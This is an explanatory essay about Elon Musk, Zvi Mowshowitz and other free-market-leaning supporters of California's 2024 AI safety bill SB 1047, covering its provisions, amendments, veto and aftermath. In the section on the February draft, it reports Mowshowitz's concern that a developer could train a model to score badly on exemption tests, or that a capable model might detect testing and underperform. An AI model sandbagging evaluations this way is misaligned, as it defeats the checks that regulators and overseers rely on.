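# Libertarian-leaning and tech-industry supporters of California's SB 1047

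## What SB 1047 required and why free-market groups opposed it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon, and to publish a plan for doing so. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Most free-market organisations and venture capitalists opposed the bill. A smaller group who might have been expected to oppose it too either backed it or judged it reasonable, including Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin (a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum) and the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander. Their reasons depend on the bill's contents, which changed considerably between February and August.

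### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill with help from AI safety advocates. In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsors" are the groups outside the legislature that promote it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists the sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. It lists three business associations among the opponents: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

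SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024 and passed the Senate on 21 May, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate vote was 32 to 1, according to the committee's analysis. On 28 August the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16, the count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* instead gives 41 to 9, probably a tally from before every member had registered a vote. The Senate approved the amended bill on 29 August. It reached the governor on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

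Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, the industry's term for the most advanced systems of the day. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes that group as the link between the veto and Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on transparency, in September 2025.

### What the final text required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on additional data) took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

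From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the bill's operation thresholds but not its dollar thresholds, which would have changed only with inflation. Because computation gets cheaper over time, the dollar thresholds would eventually have determined which models the bill covered. A start-up training a model for $20 million would have stayed outside the bill unless the legislature passed another law.

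The catastrophes that the bill aimed to prevent had their own term, "critical harm", with four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime;
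- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The bill's central duty was to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means taking the precautions that a reasonable person would take, given their costs and benefits. Californians already owe each other a very similar duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing an earlier version of the bill, cited the section of the Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared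 with the plans of rivals with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a good plan would have helped a developer's defence but not made it immune from liability.

The bill mostly added steps that developers had to take in advance to their existing duty. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its testing procedure and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The developer had to name senior staff responsible for the protocol, review it every year, publish a copy and send that copy to the state attorney general. The developer could redact trade secrets, legally confidential information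 and anything dangerous to public safety, but the attorney general could ask for the full version.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. The bill did not prescribe particular tests, and no official had to approve a release.

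Developers would also have had duties after releasing a model. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would also have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Such incidents could include the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) or a failure of its controls.

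The shutdown requirement caused more alarm than its wording justified. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) recounts the argument of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, that outside developers would hesitate to build on a model its maker might have to switch off, and that open-source and academic work would suffer. The final text covered only training runs and copies "controlled by the developer", so a company that had released its weights for anyone to download had no duty to disable the copies on other people's machines. Li's worry did apply to customers who used a model through the developer's own servers.

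Operators of large computing clusters had separate obligations. The bill defined a cluster by its network speed and by a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, ask whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. These checks were similar to the "know your customer" checks that banks apply. The operator also had to be able to shut down the customer's work.

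The bill protected employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. Unlike the rest of the bill, this protection also covered warnings about models below the size threshold, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that those models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

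The bill left enforcement of the developers' duties to the attorney general, who could sue for damages and court orders. A court could impose civil penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. A developer that failed to publish its protocol, without causing any such harm or threat, risked a court order but no civil penalty. The bill neither gave injured members of the public a new right to sue developers nor changed their existing rights.

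### What the amendments changed

The bill that Wiener introduced in February was considerably harsher. The policy analyst Dean Ball attacked it that same week in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, on the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The first draft had no dollar threshold and covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Ball pointed out that open-source developers routinely match last year's best systems at a fraction of the cost, so the draft would have covered start-ups too. The draft also asked developers to determine, before training, that they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Developers who could not do so faced more restrictions.

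To test that standard, Ball posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote the email, which a hacker could have used for phishing. Ball argued that no developer could rule out such a use in advance, any more than Apple could guarantee that nobody would commit a crime with a MacBook.

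Amendments in June and August addressed much of this criticism. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the second round. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, was a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors and so an interested party, but the final text matches his explanation. Anthropic, an AI company that the bill would have regulated, had proposed some of the changes.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | Final text |
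|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | None in February; $100 million by June | $100 million, plus $10 million for fine-tuning |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities in February; "reasonable assurance" in June | Reasonable care |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
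| Oversight | Frontier Model Division, a new office with power to charge fees; by June, under a five-member board | No Division; a nine-member board to approve rules from the Government Operations Agency |
| Outside audits | From 2028, in the June version | From 2026 |

Developers had worried about the perjury clause more than they needed to. Perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false, but Ball took the clause to mean that an executive who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. The final text would probably also have excluded Ball's example of a phishing email, because a request to reset passwords is not a set of precise instructions for a cyberattack.

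Some changes did not favour the industry. Audits would start two years earlier, and developers now had to publish protocols and audit reports that earlier drafts would have sent only to the Division. The board was already in the June version, before the August amendments. When the Division was removed from the bill, its three most important jobs passed to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.

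### The free-market objection

Free-market opponents held that the government should punish people who use AI to do harm and leave developers alone. They saw a general-purpose model as a tool like a computer. Using one to attack a power grid or make a weapon is already a crime, and the authorities already spend heavily on preventing such crimes. Opponents argued that duties that apply before any harm has occurred require developers to predict misuse they cannot foresee, which causes delays, adds legal fees and keeps some products from being built. In their view, large companies can absorb these burdens and small ones cannot, so the rules protect incumbents. Developers of open models are in an even worse position, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Some opponents added that a regulator, once created, looks for more to regulate. Others objected to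 California setting the rules. CalChamber (2024) argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government, and Ball feared that a California rule would in practice bind the whole country.

The amendments weakened the argument about small companies, which the dollar thresholds largely exempted, and reduced the penalties a developer could face before anyone was hurt. The objection to advance regulation still applied, because a covered developer would still have had to write a plan, publish it, test against it and pay an auditor, whether or not its models had ever harmed anyone.

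Not all opponents of SB 1047 objected on free-market grounds. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought the bill as companies that it would have regulated. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that it dealt with hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Newsom vetoed it for other reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on size could give the public "a false sense of security", because small specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Although the veto was what free-market opponents wanted, Newsom rejected much of their case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and allowed that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

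Kohler writes that the two sides disagreed about whether frontier models may pose catastrophic risk, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether regulating misuse would work better than regulating development. Someone who distrusts regulation can accept that the models may pose such a risk and still oppose the bill because they would rather regulate misuse, and one would have expected a libertarian who worried about AI to take this position. SB 1047 included several things libertarians usually resist: paperwork before any injury, mandatory audits, a state board with appointed members, and a California rule with effects far beyond California. AI safety and progressive advocacy organisations campaigned for the bill, while the business lobbies that normally share free-market positions opposed it. Musk, Mowshowitz, Alexander and Buterin therefore had to explain why this bill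 was different from the regulation they disliked elsewhere, or why the danger justified it anyway, and they did not all give the same answer.

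## Elon Musk: AI should be regulated like any other risky product

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI in 2023, gave SB 1047 its most famous endorsement on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly vote. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* quotes his post on X, the social network he owns. Musk called the decision "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but concluded that, all things considered, "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He explained that he had advocated regulating AI for over 20 years, just as "any product/technology that is a potential risk to the public" is regulated.

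Musk did not explain why the call was tough or mention any of the bill's provisions, so it is unclear from the post whether the August amendments had won him over or whether he would have backed the February draft as well. The word "probably" also made his endorsement weaker than most headlines suggested. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) reports that he also said he was "just being consistent" with what he had been saying for 20 years.

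Investors and founders replied within a day, and the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance published a round-up. Bindu Reddy, who heads the AI company Abacus.AI, asked why Musk would hurt xAI's own prospects. Ari Paul, the chief investment officer of BlockTower Capital, thought it obvious that Musk must "now want a regulatory moat" to keep competitors out, since xAI had finished its data centre. Einar Vollset of the venture fund TinySeed worried about open-source models. Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate* reports that Vitalik Buterin replied by asking Musk what evidence there was that the bill would restrict models with open weights. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten after the veto that Musk's endorsement had excited him more than any other, because opponents could hardly cast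 Musk as a nanny-state Democrat.

### Ten years of warnings

Musk's public record on AI regulation goes back about ten years, half as long as he claimed. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon", and that he was inclined to favour some national or even international oversight. He co-founded OpenAI the following year. He made his fullest argument on 15 July 2017, when Nevada governor Brian Sandoval interviewed him at a National Governors Association meeting. Fortune (2017) remarked on how dire his warning was and how forcefully he asked the government to step in.

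e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview* is a transcript of what he said about AI. Musk started from the way regulation usually comes about: bad things happen, the public protests, and years later, over the objections of the industry, an agency appears. He thought society could survive that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because their failures hurt some people and leave society as a whole standing. AI was a danger to civilisation itself, so a government that waited for the harm would act too late.

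Musk also argued that competition keeps any one company from pausing alone. A company that holds back will lose to a rival that does not, and its shareholders will ask why it is moving so slowly. A regulator, he said, can make "all the teams in the game" pause together and let them continue once it is convinced that the technology is safe. Taken literally, this describes a system of government approval, which SB 1047 would not have set up.

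Musk offered sceptics an analogy to aviation. He said hardly anyone would abolish the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and trust manufacturers not to cut corners after a bad quarter, and that even "extremely libertarian and free market" people probably want somebody to keep an eye on aircraft makers. Musk described himself as "against over regulation", but he spoke of libertarians as other people, and the interview doesn't support calling him one.

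The analogy is weaker than Musk made it sound. Some prominent free-market thinkers reject this kind of product regulation. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration. The industries Musk named also operate under quite different rules. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator investigates and orders recalls afterwards. SB 1047 was closer to the rules for cars, because the developer would have run the tests and signed the statement of compliance. But carmakers must meet detailed official standards, while SB 1047 gave AI developers only the general standard of reasonable care.

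A few weeks after the interview, Musk moderated his position. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) reports that he said on a Tesla earnings call that any risk to the public deserves "at least insight from the government", which he distinguished from oversight. He said the government should first find out what is going on and then decide which rules are appropriate, and he denied wanting to stop AI development. Much of SB 1047 fits the first step, since published protocols, audit reports and notices of safety incidents would have shown the government what developers were doing. The duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk are rules, and so belong to the second step.

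In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that September, after a closed meeting with senators, he told reporters that AI needed a referee. His support for some AI law was therefore predictable. *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (TechCrunch, 2024) still reasonably describes his support for SB 1047 as unexpected, because he had spent that summer attacking regulators, especially California's government.

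### The summer of 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024. Trump's party had just adopted a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, then the only federal rule for the largest models. Hetzner (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that the order used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, and that Biden's successor could easily undo it.

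Three days later Musk announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters from California to Texas and that X would follow. He said the final straw was a new California law that barred school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's change of gender identity, but he also blamed the many earlier laws that he believed attacked families and companies. On 12 August, in a live conversation with Trump on X, he proposed a government efficiency commission to examine how taxpayers' money is spent and offered to serve on it. Two weeks later, he recommended that California's legislature pass SB 1047, which would regulate his own AI company.

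One consistent position is that the government should act in advance where a technology could do irreparable damage, and otherwise leave businesses alone. Someone who holds it can object to California's taxes, school laws and permits and still want a safety law for the largest AI models. Musk came close to this position in 2017. SBS's *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate* reports that he asked governors to lift the state franchise laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, and then, at the same meeting, asked for AI regulation. The two requests were compatible because franchise laws protect dealers from competition and have little to do with safety.

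He did not state the principle in 2024, however, and his post that August suggests a different one. In 2017 Musk called AI "a rare case" because it was unlike cars, aircraft and drugs, so he could support regulating it while still disliking regulation in general. In 2024 he wanted to regulate AI like any other risky product. By that reasoning, he must also accept safety regulators in general, including those that oversee his own companies.

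On 17 September 2024 the FAA, which Musk had held up as indispensable in 2017, proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for allegedly breaking the terms of its launch licences. Musk answered that SpaceX would sue for regulatory overreach. Disputing a fine is consistent with supporting the agency, but the episode shows that comparing AI with other regulated products settles little, since Musk thought those products were often overregulated. He never explained how a state agency would avoid overregulating AI, which was what the bill's free-market opponents most wanted to know.

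### Motive

Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) suggested that Musk might have had motives beyond a wish for regulation. He had called for a pause while continuing his own AI work, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals used. He was also fighting OpenAI, which he had left in 2018 and had by then sued twice, the second time on 5 August. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047 on 21 August, and Musk posted his support five days later. A cynic could suspect that Musk, who had a new data centre, backed the bill because OpenAI had just opposed it.

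SB 1047 would have been a poor tool for that purpose, however, because it would have applied to xAI on the same terms as to OpenAI. TechCrunch noted that Musk's pledge to leave California would not have exempted xAI. The company was also large enough to be covered. It had just opened a computing cluster in Memphis, built for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so the whole cluster, running at 40 percent of its peak, would pass the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, a low price for 2024, that training would cost about $140 million, also above the bill's $100 million threshold.

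Paul's theory of a regulatory moat is also weak because the cost threshold exempted most of the start-ups that a moat is supposed to keep out. The bill could have deterred only newcomers with $100 million to spend on a single model, and a written plan and a yearly audit would have been a small part of their budgets. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had more market share to protect than xAI, all opposed the bill. And if Axios was right that xAI used fewer safeguards than its rivals, it would have had to change more than they would have to comply.

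The best evidence that Musk was sincere is how early he began warning about AI. He asked for regulation in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and again in 2017, six years before he founded xAI. A commercial motive cannot explain opinions that old, but it could explain why he spoke up about this bill when he did, and nothing on the public record rules that out.

Musk's connection to Dan Hendrycks may be a more ordinary explanation for the timing of the endorsement. Hendrycks, an AI researcher, founded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was one of SB 1047's three sponsors. He was also Musk's safety adviser at xAI. The connection was public well before the endorsement. On 15 July, Fortune (2024) described Hendrycks as both an adviser to xAI and a proponent of the bill. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's decision to weigh in, but neither Hendrycks nor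 Musk has published an account of what they discussed.

The double role looks like a conflict of interest, and opponents of the bill accused Hendrycks of having one on other grounds. According to Alexander, he responded by giving up about $20 million of equity in an AI company. At xAI he took a salary of one dollar and held no shares, so he had little financial stake in the company's success. His influence would also have pushed towards more regulation of xAI, whereas critics usually fear that a company's adviser who helps to write a law will weaken it.

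### Did xAI take a position?

Musk wrote "I think" on his personal account and did not mention xAI. Alexander's later summary of the campaign lists "X.AI" as a supporter alongside Anthropic, but cites no statement by the company. The Hill's *Elon Musk comes out in support of California AI legislation* more carefully attributes the support on xAI's side to Musk alone, while quoting Anthropic's judgement that the benefits likely outweighed the costs. OpenAI and Anthropic both set out their views in formal letters, but no such letter from xAI is known.

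On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including some from xAI, signed a letter on their own behalf urging Newsom to approve the bill. The endorsement is therefore best recorded as Musk's rather than xAI's. The distinction made little practical difference in 2024, since Musk controlled xAI. It matters more for later events because most of the evidence from then concerns the company's actions, some of which Musk did not comment on.

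### What xAI did after the veto

In August 2024, Musk proposed what became the Department of Government Efficiency, which he led until May 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. Without SB 1047 or the federal order, xAI was free to decide how much safety work to do and how much of it to publish.

xAI was slower than its main competitors to publish safety documents. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which are much like SB 1047's safety and security protocols, by the next summit in February 2025. xAI met that deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months but published it in August, more than three months late. In the meantime, it released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report,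 which followed in August. One of the final framework's conditions for releasing a model was that it should lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure, which Hendrycks had helped to design.

SB 1047 would have required developers to finish a safety protocol before training a model covered by the bill. Musk told U.S. governors in 2017 that companies in a race will not slow down unless a regulator makes them, and his own company's conduct in 2025 supports that argument.

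In July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which was written to help AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. That chapter applied only to the most advanced models. The other two covered transparency and copyright. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The company thus accepted public rules against catastrophe and rejected the rest, as one would expect from Musk's views in 2017.

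Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have taken a public position on SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill of 2025. The bill would have been easy for him to support. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* lists xAI among the companies that would have to publish safety reports, and says the bill focuses on the worst kinds of risk, much as SB 1047 did. Musk's silence is weak evidence that he changed his mind, but it does suggest that he no longer wanted to spend political capital on state AI safety legislation.

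xAI then went to court against two other state laws. On 29 December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Newsom had signed it the day before he vetoed SB 1047. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, and argued that it also forced xAI to speak against its will. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the statute as modest on its face. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply with it, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that favours the law.

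In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case went on. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse that refusal on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

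The second suit, filed on 9 April 2026, challenged Colorado's AI Act, which covers AI systems that help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a flat. The act requires developers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The law went on hold while xAI sought an injunction.

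Both suits are consistent with the principle that would reconcile Musk's views. A list of training data does little to prevent a biological attack, and a biased hiring tool, though unfair, does not threaten civilisation. The suits fit less well with what he wrote in 2024, because a system that wrongly denies people jobs or loans is surely a product that poses a risk to the public.

The legal arguments are a greater difficulty because several would threaten laws well beyond those xAI was challenging. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists compelled speech, vagueness, and the regulation of companies outside the state among the grounds of the Colorado complaint. JURIST adds the claim that developing an AI model is itself an "expressive act" under the First Amendment. SB 1047 would have made developers publish their protocols, judged them by a standard of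 reasonable care, and applied to companies outside California. A court that accepted xAI's arguments in full would have had grounds to doubt the bill that Musk had supported. Lawyers plead every argument that might win, so the complaint is a poor guide to Musk's own opinions, but a company whose owner still wanted states to regulate dangerous AI had reason to choose narrower arguments.

On 29 September 2026 Musk attended a White House meeting where six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists xAI as the signatory, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* says Musk attended for SpaceX. The two accounts are compatible, since SpaceX had bought xAI in February. The promises described in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* include an assessment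 by an independent outside auditor, which SB 1047 would have made compulsory.

Signing the accord was consistent with Musk's long-standing concern about dangerous AI, and an agreement among six competitors eases a company's fear of pausing while its rivals continue. Yet Basu describes the accord as industry self-regulation, with only a vague reference to possible future laws. In 2017 Musk wanted a regulator because he expected competition to overwhelm companies' good intentions. But the accord gives no regulator the power to enforce its signatories' promises.

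## Zvi Mowshowitz: the bill applied ordinary common law with the lightest touch available

Musk recommended SB 1047 without discussing its provisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, read the whole bill at least three times in 2024 and published long commentaries on what it would do. Dean Ball, who argued with him about the bill from the start, recommended the newsletter in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* and called its author "consistently thoughtful and probing". In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Scott Alexander explained that he was sceptical of the bill at first but came to support it after reading Mowshowitz's analysis.

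Mowshowitz has a record of attacking regulation. His policy institute, Balsa, chose the Jones Act of 1920 as its first target. The act allows only ships that are American-built, American-crewed, American-flagged and at least 75 percent American-owned to carry cargo between American ports. In *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920*, Mowshowitz argued that the act destroyed the industries it was meant to protect, since a century later the country moves almost no goods between its ports by sea and builds almost no oceangoing ships.

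He gave other examples in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2 May 2024). He wanted a cost-benefit test to replace the National Environmental Policy Act's reviews of federal projects, and thought the same test would improve housing permitting. He accused the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, of favouritism and of wrecking companies' business models after the fact. He is sympathetic to libertarians in his essays on SB 1047 but does not call himself one there, so "critic of regulation" is a safer description.

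### The argument

Mowshowitz makes his fullest case in *Guide to SB 1047*, dated 20 August 2024, just after the last major amendments. Much of it depends on who would pay for a catastrophe. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, while the victims of an engineered epidemic could lose far more, and most of them would never have agreed to the risk. He imagines a developer that takes the risk because it expects things to turn out fine, could drag out any lawsuit for years, and faces no legal outcome worse than bankruptcy.

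Mowshowitz believed that the ordinary duty of reasonable care already ruled out such a gamble. He quoted a legal dictionary's example of a driver called Darcy, who speeds through a stop sign at night with her headlights off and will probably have to pay for any accident. He thought a company that released a dangerous model without reasonable precautions would be in the same position, and he expected it to lose heavily in court. He was more confident than the law warrants, because courts are often reluctant to make a manufacturer pay for a crime that a customer chose to commit.

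In his view, the bill mainly added transparency to this duty. Published plans and yearly audits would let outsiders criticise a bad plan in time to fix it, and let competitors copy a good one. After a catastrophe, both victims and the company could use the plan as evidence of whether the company had followed its own safeguards.

The government would not write these plans. Mowshowitz joked that Meta could meet the bill's definition of a safety and security protocol by submitting a document announcing that the company laughed at safety. But the document would fail the separate requirement that the protocol set out reasonable protections and tests.

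Some opponents complained that the bill duplicated existing law, and others that it would cripple the industry. Mowshowitz answered that both could not be true: "Either what you wanted to do was already illegal, or it remains legal." This is a good reply to people who said the bill banned open models. It works less well against complaints about compliance costs, because a company that had always taken reasonable care would still have had to pay for lawyers and audits. He admitted that the audits might add a real cost. A prediction market he had set up, with very few traders, gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, which is little next to $100 million of computing.

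Mowshowitz stressed that nearly all companies and all academics could ignore the bill, and he thought many people misunderstood this. Someone told him of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were correctly confident that officials could not lower the $100 million threshold.

After the veto, Mowshowitz checked share prices for signs that investors had feared the bill. On 17 September, the bill's chances of becoming law had fallen from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket, but he found no reaction in technology stocks that day or on the first trading day after the veto. He considered Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, the best indicator. His test is evidence against predictions of ruin, but it could not have detected a moderate cost. If the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 2 percent, a 26-point drop in the bill's chances should have raised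 the share price by about half a percent, and Nvidia's shares often moved several times that much in a day.

He also thought that California would regulate AI sooner or later, and that people who disliked SB 1047 would dislike its successors more. "A crisis does not typically make good law", he wrote in the August guide, and he expected a bill rushed through after a disaster to be much harsher. When Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on how people used AI, Mowshowitz predicted a growing list of things that every business using AI would have to do or prevent, as in the European Union's AI Act. He concluded that SB 1047 had probably been the "most light touch bill that we were ever going to get".

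This brought him into conflict with free-market opponents, who wanted the government to punish misuse and leave developers alone. In the May Q&A he asked how that would work once anyone could download a dangerous model. He thought the government could then only punish people after the catastrophe or prevent misuse with what he called a "global dystopian surveillance state". Duties on a handful of developers would intrude on far fewer people than surveillance would. This is probably the part of his case most persuasive to libertarians who accept that such models are coming.

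Mowshowitz was less fair to his opponents when he compared their approach to the EU's. Some of them wanted only to enforce existing criminal law, which burdens ordinary businesses less than either the AI Act or SB 1047. His warning about endless paperwork therefore doesn't apply to them, though his objection to enforcement after the fact still does.

### Reasonable care and the nuclear standard

Mowshowitz argued that developers should be glad of a standard as flexible as reasonable care. The alternatives included strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was; a government checklist, which companies would learn to game; and a panel of official experts. He assumed his readers would want none of these. However, the legal scholar Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* for applying strict liability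 to the creators of frontier models.

Mowshowitz mainly contrasted reasonable care with the standard for nuclear power, which he described as "as much safety as can be reasonably achieved". He said that the nuclear standard "does not balance costs versus benefits", whereas reasonable care does. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a $500 million disaster by one in a thousand. Its expected benefit is $500,000, so a developer could reasonably skip it. If it reduced the chance by one in a hundred, the expected benefit would be $5 million and the developer should take it. Under the nuclear standard as Mowshowitz describes it, the developer would have to take the precaution in both cases if it could.

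The contrast overstates the legal difference. American nuclear rules require operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", and under the official definition, what is reasonable depends partly on the economics of improvements relative to their public health benefits. Critics mostly object to how the rule works in practice. When nuclear power becomes cheaper or more profitable, operators can afford more precautions, regulators then regard those precautions as achievable, and the savings disappear.

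The standard of reasonable care could have changed in a similar way. A court would have compared rival developers' protocols, so each company's extra precautions could have raised expectations of the others. The court would also have weighed costs and benefits, which would have limited this effect. Mowshowitz worried more that the whole industry might be reckless and a court might accept its habits as reasonable.

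Mowshowitz was also relaxed about the vagueness of reasonable care, which he wrote "means whatever judges and juries decide it means", after they have heard the evidence. In May he had complained that the FTC judges companies in hindsight, and a jury in a negligence case does the same. Courts do have some advantages over an agency, since they hear both sides and cannot go looking for companies to pursue. But a developer could not have known for certain in advance whether its plan was good enough. Mowshowitz accepted this because the only way to provide that certainty was for the government to evaluate models before release, which he thought developers would like even less.

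### From February to August

Mowshowitz's first commentary, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, appeared on 14 February 2024, a week after Wiener introduced the bill. He thought the bill would be "net helpful" but worried mainly that it was too weak, writing, "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can."

Mowshowitz pointed to an exemption for models that scored below an existing safe model on standard tests. A developer could train its model to do badly on them. The existing model's developer might have inflated its scores, which would make it easy for a new model to score lower. A sufficiently capable model might even detect that it was being tested and underperform.

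Some of his other complaints were typical of a free-market critic. He was "generally against California trying to act like it is the federal government", even in a good cause. He called CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, a terrible idea. He also disliked a clause that would have required sellers of computing power to publish a uniform price list. He saw its appeal but feared it would stop sellers from choosing their customers or negotiating deals.

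By May the bill had many more critics, partly because of a disputed claim that the legislature was rushing it through. Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for every objection to the bill and answered them in the Q&A. He published a shorter version in the magazine Asterisk as *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* He dismissed most objections as misreadings but agreed the bill had two serious drafting faults.

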